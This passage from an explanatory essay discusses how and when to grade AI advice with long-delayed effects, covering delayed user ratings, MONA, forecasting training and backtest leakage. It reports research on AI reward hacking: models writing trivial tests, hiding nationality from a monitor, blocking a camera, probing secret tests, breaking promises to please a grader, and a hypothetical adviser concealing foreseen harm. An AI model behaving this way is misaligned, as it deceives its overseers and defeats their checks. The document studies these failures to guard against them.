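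Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got more thumbs up than average. When the harm seemed to have happened, approval depended on the type of harm. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a former partner a message that Claude had drafted. It was also low where users had adopted Claude's moral judgements, but it was still above average where they had come to believe something false.

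The low ratings partly result from the method. The researchers often recognized harmful actions by signs of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me", and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The study also compared different conversations rather than following people over time, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind.

The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more worrying. Some had adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed the theories. A later rating is better only if the rater has since found out what went wrong, so asking these people again after a month wouldn't help unless something had changed their minds.

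These cases are a small share of all use. In a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 2,000 showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed a harmful action. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

Developers also don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the replies in general, so it didn't favour such answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't penalise them either.

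### Better practice, worse exams

The best test with real consequences comes from a school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their textbooks and notes. All of them later took a test without AI. KQED gives the results, compared with the textbook group:

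| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

If the school had judged by practice scores, it would have adopted either chatbot. The test showed that the ordinary chatbot did harm and the other made no difference. Bastani and colleagues think pupils learned less because they used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

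The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the Claude study. But the two scores differ in more than their dates, because pupils had AI during practice but not during the test. For school mathematics, the test score is probably closer to what matters even if these pupils will always have AI, since they need to understand one topic to learn the next and to notice when a chatbot is wrong. The case for using the practice score would be stronger for a skill that people are happy to hand over for good, as most drivers have done with reading maps.

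### Asking the same people twice

Four studies from roughly the past thirteen months measured the same people more than once. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to Liang and colleagues' experiment. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations, then asked again when they opened an email on a related subject, on average 44 hours later. They rated 71 conversations twice. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 and rose in 8, and their ratings of accuracy fell in 20 and rose in 3.

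One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. An immediate rating would miss this kind of correction. But the sample was only eight people, and more than two thirds of the conversations the extension captured were about homework. Of the changes in the five qualities tested, only the fall in trust was statistically significant. It was barely so (p = 0.045), and with five tests it could easily be chance.

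In a much larger trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. Straight afterwards, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of them said they had followed the advice, and the difference in well-being had disappeared. An evaluator who stopped on the first day would have concluded that the advice did harm.

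Opinions of a chatbot can also improve with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot slightly more useful with each session. Those whose chatbot personalized its replies using their survey answers were at first less inclined to take its advice than people with an ordinary chatbot, but they gradually caught up. Each session was a new conversation, though, so the study doesn't show whether people who warmed to the chatbot also changed their minds about its earlier advice.

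The longest gap, about a year, was in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 users answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts. They didn't assign anyone to use the service, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to it more.

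A developer could not apply one fixed correction to immediate ratings, because later measurements were lower for the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings, higher for the personal advice, and unchanged for the shopping chatbot trained with hindsight.

### From minutes to decades

The gaps in these studies run from minutes to a year. The studies show that grading at a later date can reverse the verdict, but nobody has measured how often this happens to AI advice over decades. The studies also don't show which later date is right.

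In the shop, the second rating was better than the first because it used everything that went into the first, plus one fact that settled whether the product met the customer's stated requirement. A third rating might have been different again. Someone who bought the $1,438 television could find after two years that there was hardly anything to watch in 8K, and wish they had bought the $1,010 one.

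Liang and colleagues prove that with enough hindsight, a comparison between two chatbots comes as close as you like to the true difference in benefit. The largest possible error after N steps is:

d^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − d)

Here R is the difference between the best and worst possible result in one step, and d is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With a yearly discount rate r, d is 1 ÷ (1 + r).

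The proof doesn't help to choose a date for judging a decision with long effects. Without discounting, d is 1 and the formula sets no limit on the error. With discounting, the limit shrinks slowly. Suppose one option can be at most 10 units a year better or worse than another and the discount rate is 3%. After ten years, the effects still to come could total up to 248 units in either direction, while the invented decision that gained 10 a year had built up only 85 by then. The proof also takes the discount rate as given, although the rate largely determines which years matter.

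Over such periods the results would depend almost entirely on the simulator. Even a weak simulator worked in the shop because it had to do little more than check a product's features. A simulator that used only what scientists knew about DDT in 1945 would have shown malaria falling and might well have shown healthy birds. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a user's because the chatbot can't persuade the simulator to make them. They are right about persuasion, but training can still favour any advice whose harms the simulator misses.

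It would also be hard to check whether a fifty-year simulation was accurate. Researchers could wait fifty years or test the simulator on old decisions. But a simulator built from a modern language model was probably trained on accounts of how DDT turned out, so a correct "forecast" from 1945 would be little evidence that it could forecast the effects of a decision made today.

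## Choosing evaluation dates for AI decisions

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to subsidize irrigation. The system recommends the subsidy, and the effects follow the invented stream of +10 a year for ten years, −4 a year for the next forty, and +1 a year after that. Training makes the system more likely to recommend such policies if its developers grade the advice by the total at year 10 (+100) or year 120 (+10), and less likely if they grade it by the total at year 50 (−60).

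The later grades would come too late to correct the model that gave the advice. Developers now replace their models within months, so a model graded after fifty years will have stopped running decades earlier, perhaps after giving the same advice to a hundred other governments. A late grade can still help correct a method, for example by showing that advisers of this kind need to look more than ten years ahead.

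Someone who must grade the system today could approve or reject the plan before anyone acts on it, measure the results on one fixed date, give provisional grades on several dates, or leave the judgement to people in the future who have had time to think.

### Approving the plan in advance

The main argument for grading an AI's reasoning instead of its results is that the AI may be able to influence how people measure the results. Suppose the government adds up all the benefits and harms in year 10, including any fall in water levels. The AI could raise its grade by recommending the subsidy in year 1 and a cut to the survey of wells in year 5, and each recommendation might look reasonable by itself. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Hacks that take several steps are especially hard to spot.

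Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the incentive for such hacks. The name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two kinds of training favour different actions:

ordinary training: the action with the highest (reward now + expected later rewards)

MONA: the action with the highest (reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later)

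Under MONA, the AI gains nothing from a better-looking total in year 10, because its grade doesn't include that total. It gains from cutting the survey only if the overseer thinks the cut is a good idea. The overseer can spend months deciding, commission research or set up a prediction market, so this approval can be much better informed than a quick judgment. But the approval must not depend on the actual results of the AI's action.

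The Google DeepMind researchers compared the methods in small test environments, with the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests and for a program that passed them, but nobody checked whether the tests were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that poor programs could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on a separate, thorough set.

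In another experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without the nationality.

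MONA's protection failed when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval score. The model in training soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen one. This is why they disagree with Liang and colleagues, whose training method shows raters a simulated result. Farquhar's team would rather grade before the results are known and find other ways to deal with flattery, which MONA can't prevent because flattery takes only one step.

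These are toy problems, and both language tasks have only two steps, so they show that the idea can work but not that it would work for policy advice. A drawback of MONA is that overseers won't approve a brilliant plan they can't understand, such as the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, whose hacks people could still catch and correct. That advice may be out of date, because in June 2026 the evaluation group METR reported a hack in several steps, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

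Approving a decision in advance doesn't remove the problem of choosing a date either, because the overseer must still choose how far ahead to forecast. An overseer who looks ten years ahead will approve the irrigation subsidy, while one who looks fifty years ahead and forecasts well will reject it. At any horizon, the overseer will miss harms that nobody can foresee, as the officials who approved DDT in 1945 failed to foresee that it would thin birds' eggshells.

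### A fixed date becomes a target

Measuring results on a single date helps because a persuasive explanation can't change them. *CEO-Bench*, for example, scores cash on hand on day 500. But a system that learns how its grader works may start aiming for a high score instead of helping the people it is supposed to help.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model serves its developers or its grader. Both kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. For the other copy, they swapped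 the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The researchers found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or leaders, while their choices between other authorities changed relatively little.

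The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The researchers also didn't test different grading dates. But the date is one more fact about a grader, and a model that adjusts its quotation marks to please the grader could probably also learn to produce work that scores well on a particular date.

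Suppose the adviser could instead recommend a policy worth a steady +6 a year. By year 10 that policy has gained 60 and the subsidy 100. By year 50 the steady policy has gained 300 and the subsidy has a net loss of 60. An adviser that knows it will be graded in year 10 does better by recommending the subsidy, even if it can foresee the next forty years. So grading in year 10 doesn't train the system to recognize later harm, and it rewards a system that knows about the harm but doesn't disclose it.

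One partial remedy is for evaluators to set the date in advance, keep it hidden from the system, and add a few checks at random times. A capable model may still predict roughly when people will look.

### Several dates with provisional grades

With more than one date, someone has to decide how to combine the grades.

| Date | Total so far | Change since the last grade |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | +100 | +100 |
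| Year 50 | −60 | −160 |
| Year 120 | +10 | +70 |

The three totals average about +17, so a developer who uses the average will still reward the advice, while one who uses the worst total will penalize it. A developer could also reward only the change since the last grade. A system that lasted through all three dates would then end up with the final total, +10, and would gain nothing overall from the high first grade. But no model lasts that long, so the adviser would receive the +100 and a successor would receive the −160 for a decision it never made.

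A better provisional grade adds a forecast to what people have measured:

provisional grade = total measured so far + current forecast of later effects

In year 10 the total is +100. If forecasters already expect losses of 4 a year until year 50, the provisional grade is 100 − 160 = −60. In year 30 the total is +20 and the forecast for the next twenty years is −80, so the grade is still −60. If the horizon stays the same, the grade changes only when a forecast was wrong.

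Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary training that has the same form. It counts actual rewards for a fixed number of steps, then adds the overseer's estimate of the rest. They tested different numbers of steps in a simple grid game where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. When the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent had to count more steps to finish the task, but with too many it learned to block the camera. This suggests that when forecasts are bad, it helps to rely on measurement for longer, but not for so long that the system gains by interfering with the measurements.

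Governments have more experience with provisional verdicts than AI developers do. For example, the Stockholm Convention's regular reviews of DDT let a country change its policy each time. An AI developer would also need someone still there to act on later verdicts.

### Leaving the judgement to people who have had time to think

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to make an AI reveal what it knows, but it also proposes postponing the hardest questions. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and could tamper with the camera to make the diamond look safe. If people could get honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still there or whether a person is alive and well, they wouldn't need to ask an AI what a good future looks like. The AI could keep them safe, gather resources for them and wait while they work out what they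 want.

Under the proposal, you look at the people you might become over the next 24 hours, depending on what the AI does, and pick the one you would most trust to judge what comes next. You can also pick somebody else. That person picks the next judge in the same way, and so on for many rounds. The AI then chooses the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like most, so nobody has to wait a century for the actual verdict.

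Christiano and colleagues think an AI needs to predict little more about distant opinions than that future people will want to be safe and to have choices left. So the scheme favours decisions people can reverse. An adviser trained this way might recommend an irrigation subsidy that ends after ten years unless the government renews it. If ending it prevented the later losses, the country would keep most of the early gain of 100.

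The obvious danger is that an AI could get a good grade by changing the judges. The report imagines someone who sees a ten-second advertisement written by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Asked about it then, they would be delighted with how things turned out. Christiano and colleagues suggest two defences:

- People in one possible future should judge a different one, so that an AI can't improve its grade by making the inhabitants easy to please. This would also help with the problem that people tend to be glad of whatever policy shaped their lives.
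- The AI should compare many futures that looked equally good beforehand. If you come to love paperclips only in the future where you saw that advertisement, your opinion there deserves little weight.

The paper points out that the second defence would fail if people could think clearly only in an ordinary atmosphere and slowly went mad in most others, because most futures would then give the wrong answer. The paper also assumes that people are basically reasonable and that keeping them safe is fairly easy, and it admits that small errors in choosing each judge could add up. It replies that people already run this last risk, since their daily choices affect who they will become.

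The plan also depends on honest answers about things people can't check. In 2021 its authors hoped for significant progress on this problem within a year. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) took up the same problem more than four years later, and its title is discouraging. For now, deferral is more useful as a reason to prefer reversible decisions than as a way to judge decisions.

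### Which scheme to train on

| Scheme | What it rewards | What it misses | Who defends or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Plans that an informed overseer expects to work | Unforeseen harms; good plans nobody understands; flattery | Farquhar and colleagues |
| One outcome date | A high measured total on that date | Everything later; interference with the measurement | Designers of tests such as *CEO-Bench* |
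| Several provisional grades | Results that hold up, if someone can still act on the grades | Effects after the last date that nobody forecasts | Governments, in the Stockholm reviews of DDT |
| Later deliberation | Keeping people safe and their choices open | Slow manipulation of the judges; whatever an AI conceals | Christiano and colleagues |

For advice with effects over decades, overseers' approval in advance is the most sensible basis for training. It is available while the model still exists, and it doesn't reward the model for interfering with later measurements. Its serious weakness is that the overseers may be wrong, so they should be told the later results. For example, if advisers keep recommending subsidies that empty wells, the overseers who approved them need to learn to check the effect on wells before approving more.

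This division works only if the results reach the overseers slowly and after scrutiny. A developer who retrained an automatic overseer on the latest results every week would bring back ordinary outcome grading and its incentives to cheat.

### Training on forecasts that resolve soon

Since nobody can wait fifty years, developers look for quicker ways to improve an AI's judgement. One is to train it on forecasts of events that will soon be settled. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score:

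Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 100% scores 0.30. Over many questions, forecasters do best by giving honest probabilities, and one unlucky result matters little.

In *Future-as-Label*, a language model makes four separate forecasts of the same event. Once the outcome is known, the developers score all four and adjust the model to favour the reasoning behind the better ones. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let the model search for its own evidence. Training improved the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities matched how often things happened, by 30–40%. The model also learned to search less,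 2.25 times per attempt instead of 3.8. It finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, an older but much larger model, at about 5% of the cost. However, the scores of 0.254 and 0.256 on 265 questions are too close to mean much.

Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for a single outcome during this training can teach it to rationalize what happened. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), models can also drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough training, a sign that they have stopped weighing evidence properly. Stopping the training early helps prevent this drift.

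The larger limitation is the short forecast horizon. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained partly on questions written by a language model, each due to resolve three to seven days after the forecast. Skill at such questions is probably useful to a policy adviser, but it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting groundwater in year 40. An adviser also has to know what would happen under each option, and these questions only test predictions of what will happen. The closest substitute is to have the adviser forecast the early effects of its own recommendation, such as water levels after two years, and to score those forecasts as they resolve.

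### Replaying old decisions

Developers could instead give an AI the evidence available in 1945, ask whether to spray DDT, and compare its answer with what happened over the next eighty years. This would let them judge a decision over a long horizon without waiting. Unfortunately, most models' training data includes descriptions of what happened.

Telling a model to ignore what it has read doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from forecasting tournaments, some settled before the models' training data ended and some after. The models did better on the older questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 left 52% of that advantage. The students in Fischhoff's experiment had the same trouble ignoring the outcome of the Gurkha war.

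The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, did worse, at 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions about events too recent for either model's training data.

Reading the models' explanations doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning gave explanations free of forbidden facts 98.8% of the time, yet they kept a larger advantage than the other models. The instruction worked much better for business questions than for political ones, perhaps because political events get more coverage. If so, DDT would be one of the worst test cases.

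Even a faint memory helps a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls a forecast part of the way towards the true answer:

reduction in the Brier score = honest score × w × (2 − w)

Here w is the share of the distance from the honest forecast to the truth that a leak moves the forecast, from 0 to 1. Suppose an honest forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens. The forecast scores 0.64. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, which removes three quarters of the error. The effect is largest for surprising outcomes, which best test whether an adviser can foresee trouble.

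The usual check for leakage is to see whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't establish whether leakage occurred, because models also legitimately know more about periods close to that date. Four of the five leading models they tried failed the check on questions whose answers the models couldn't have seen. Evaluators need an outside reference, such as a sudden jump in error exactly where the training data ends, or a similar model that definitely hasn't seen the answers. Using such references, the researchers found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check.

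Leaks also come from outside the model:

- **Search.** *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions and found that later information often got through.
- **The choice of question.** *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that people who write questions about the past already know what became important. A model asked in a replay of 1945 whether an insecticide might harm birds' eggs has received a large hint.

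The cleanest solution is to train a model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a series of twelve small models whose training data ends in different years. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others with much earlier cutoffs, including some between 1913 and 1946, which would suit the DDT decision. This is hard to do properly. One of the listed models can name the American president of 1936, although its training text should end in 1930. A model trained only on old text is also a different and usually much weaker system than the one an evaluator wants to grade.

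Even a perfect replay would lack the results of choices people didn't make. If the AI advised against DDT in 1945, nobody could look up how many people would then have died of malaria. Replays are therefore better for scoring forecasts about what people actually did than for grading advice to choose differently.

### Weeks of replayed events in ReLiveGym

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) avoids most of the leakage by replaying only recent events. It gives AI agents real news, market prices, company filings and social media posts from after March 1, 2026, which is later than the known training data of the models tested. A simulated clock controls what an agent can see. Over several simulated weeks, the agent decides when to wake up, what to check and when to act, within a fixed budget.

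Two of the eight tasks let agents learn from settled results. In one, the agent must raise an alert about news before the news moves a price on a prediction market. In the other, it must pick Reddit posts that will become popular. Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using the results. With "memory", the agent gets a daily summary of its actions and their results. With "best of three", three copies of the agent run at once, and each day only the actions of the copy with the best record so far count.

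The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher for agents that catch the right events without raising false alarms. Each score is an average over three methods of deciding when to wake.

| Model | Feedback | News alerts | Popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | None | 13.8 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | Memory | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | Best of three | 13.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | None | 12.4 | 29.6 |
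| Qwen3.7-plus | Memory | 13.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | Best of three | 12.0 | 38.5 |

Feedback seems to have helped agents pick popular posts but made almost no difference to news alerts. The gains on posts are uncertain because repeated runs of the same setup often differed by 10 or 20 points and some agents ran out of money before the end.

Many agents chose a routine at the start and never changed it. One Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while agents that woke every six hours scored 38. Best of three improved the scores for posts in all six combinations of model and waking method, but memory lowered them in one. Jin and colleagues conclude that memory alone may not be enough to make an agent abandon a bad strategy. So early results may be more useful for choosing between agents than for correcting one that has started badly.

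ReLiveGym can't test policy advice, because nothing an agent does, including sending alerts and making recommendations, changes the replayed world. ReLiveGym can show whether an agent stays attentive for a month and learns from its mistakes, both of which a long-run adviser would need to do.

### A record for each decision

Models and evaluators will both change before the last effects arrive, so whoever grades the advice in year 50 will depend on what people wrote down in year 1. The record for the irrigation subsidy might look like this:

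| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and alternative | Subsidize irrigation, compared with keeping the present policy |
| Adviser | Model version, instructions, and a dated copy of everything it could see |
| Forecast | +10 a year until year 10 (range 8 to 12), then −2 a year until year 50 (range −3 to 0) |
| Reasons | Larger harvests at first; wells fall slowly later |
| Grade for the choice | Given in year 1 by reviewers who check the well data themselves |
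| Dates | Years 2, 10, 15, 30 and 50, plus random checks, none of them disclosed to the adviser |
| Who acts on later grades | A named office that can change the subsidy and the rules for approving advice |
| Grounds for reopening | An effect outside its range; a faulty measurement or comparison; evidence the adviser had but left out; harm to a group nobody considered |

The forecast lets people notice trouble long before the total turns negative. The subsidy was forecast to gain 90 by the end of year 15 but has gained only 80, because the losses are 4 a year instead of 2. The office reopens the grade because 80 is outside the range. If it now expects losses of 4 a year until year 50, the provisional grade falls from +20 to −60, twenty-one years before the running total turns negative.

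Reopening the forecast doesn't automatically change the grade for the original choice. To regrade that choice, the office should give the evidence available in year 1 to reviewers who don't know what happened to the wells and ask what range they would have set. If they also choose −3 to 0, the adviser made a reasonable recommendation and the method needs better data on groundwater. If the evidence already pointed to losses of 4 a year, the adviser and the people who approved its advice made a mistake in year 1, and the office should check the other recommendations they made in the same way.
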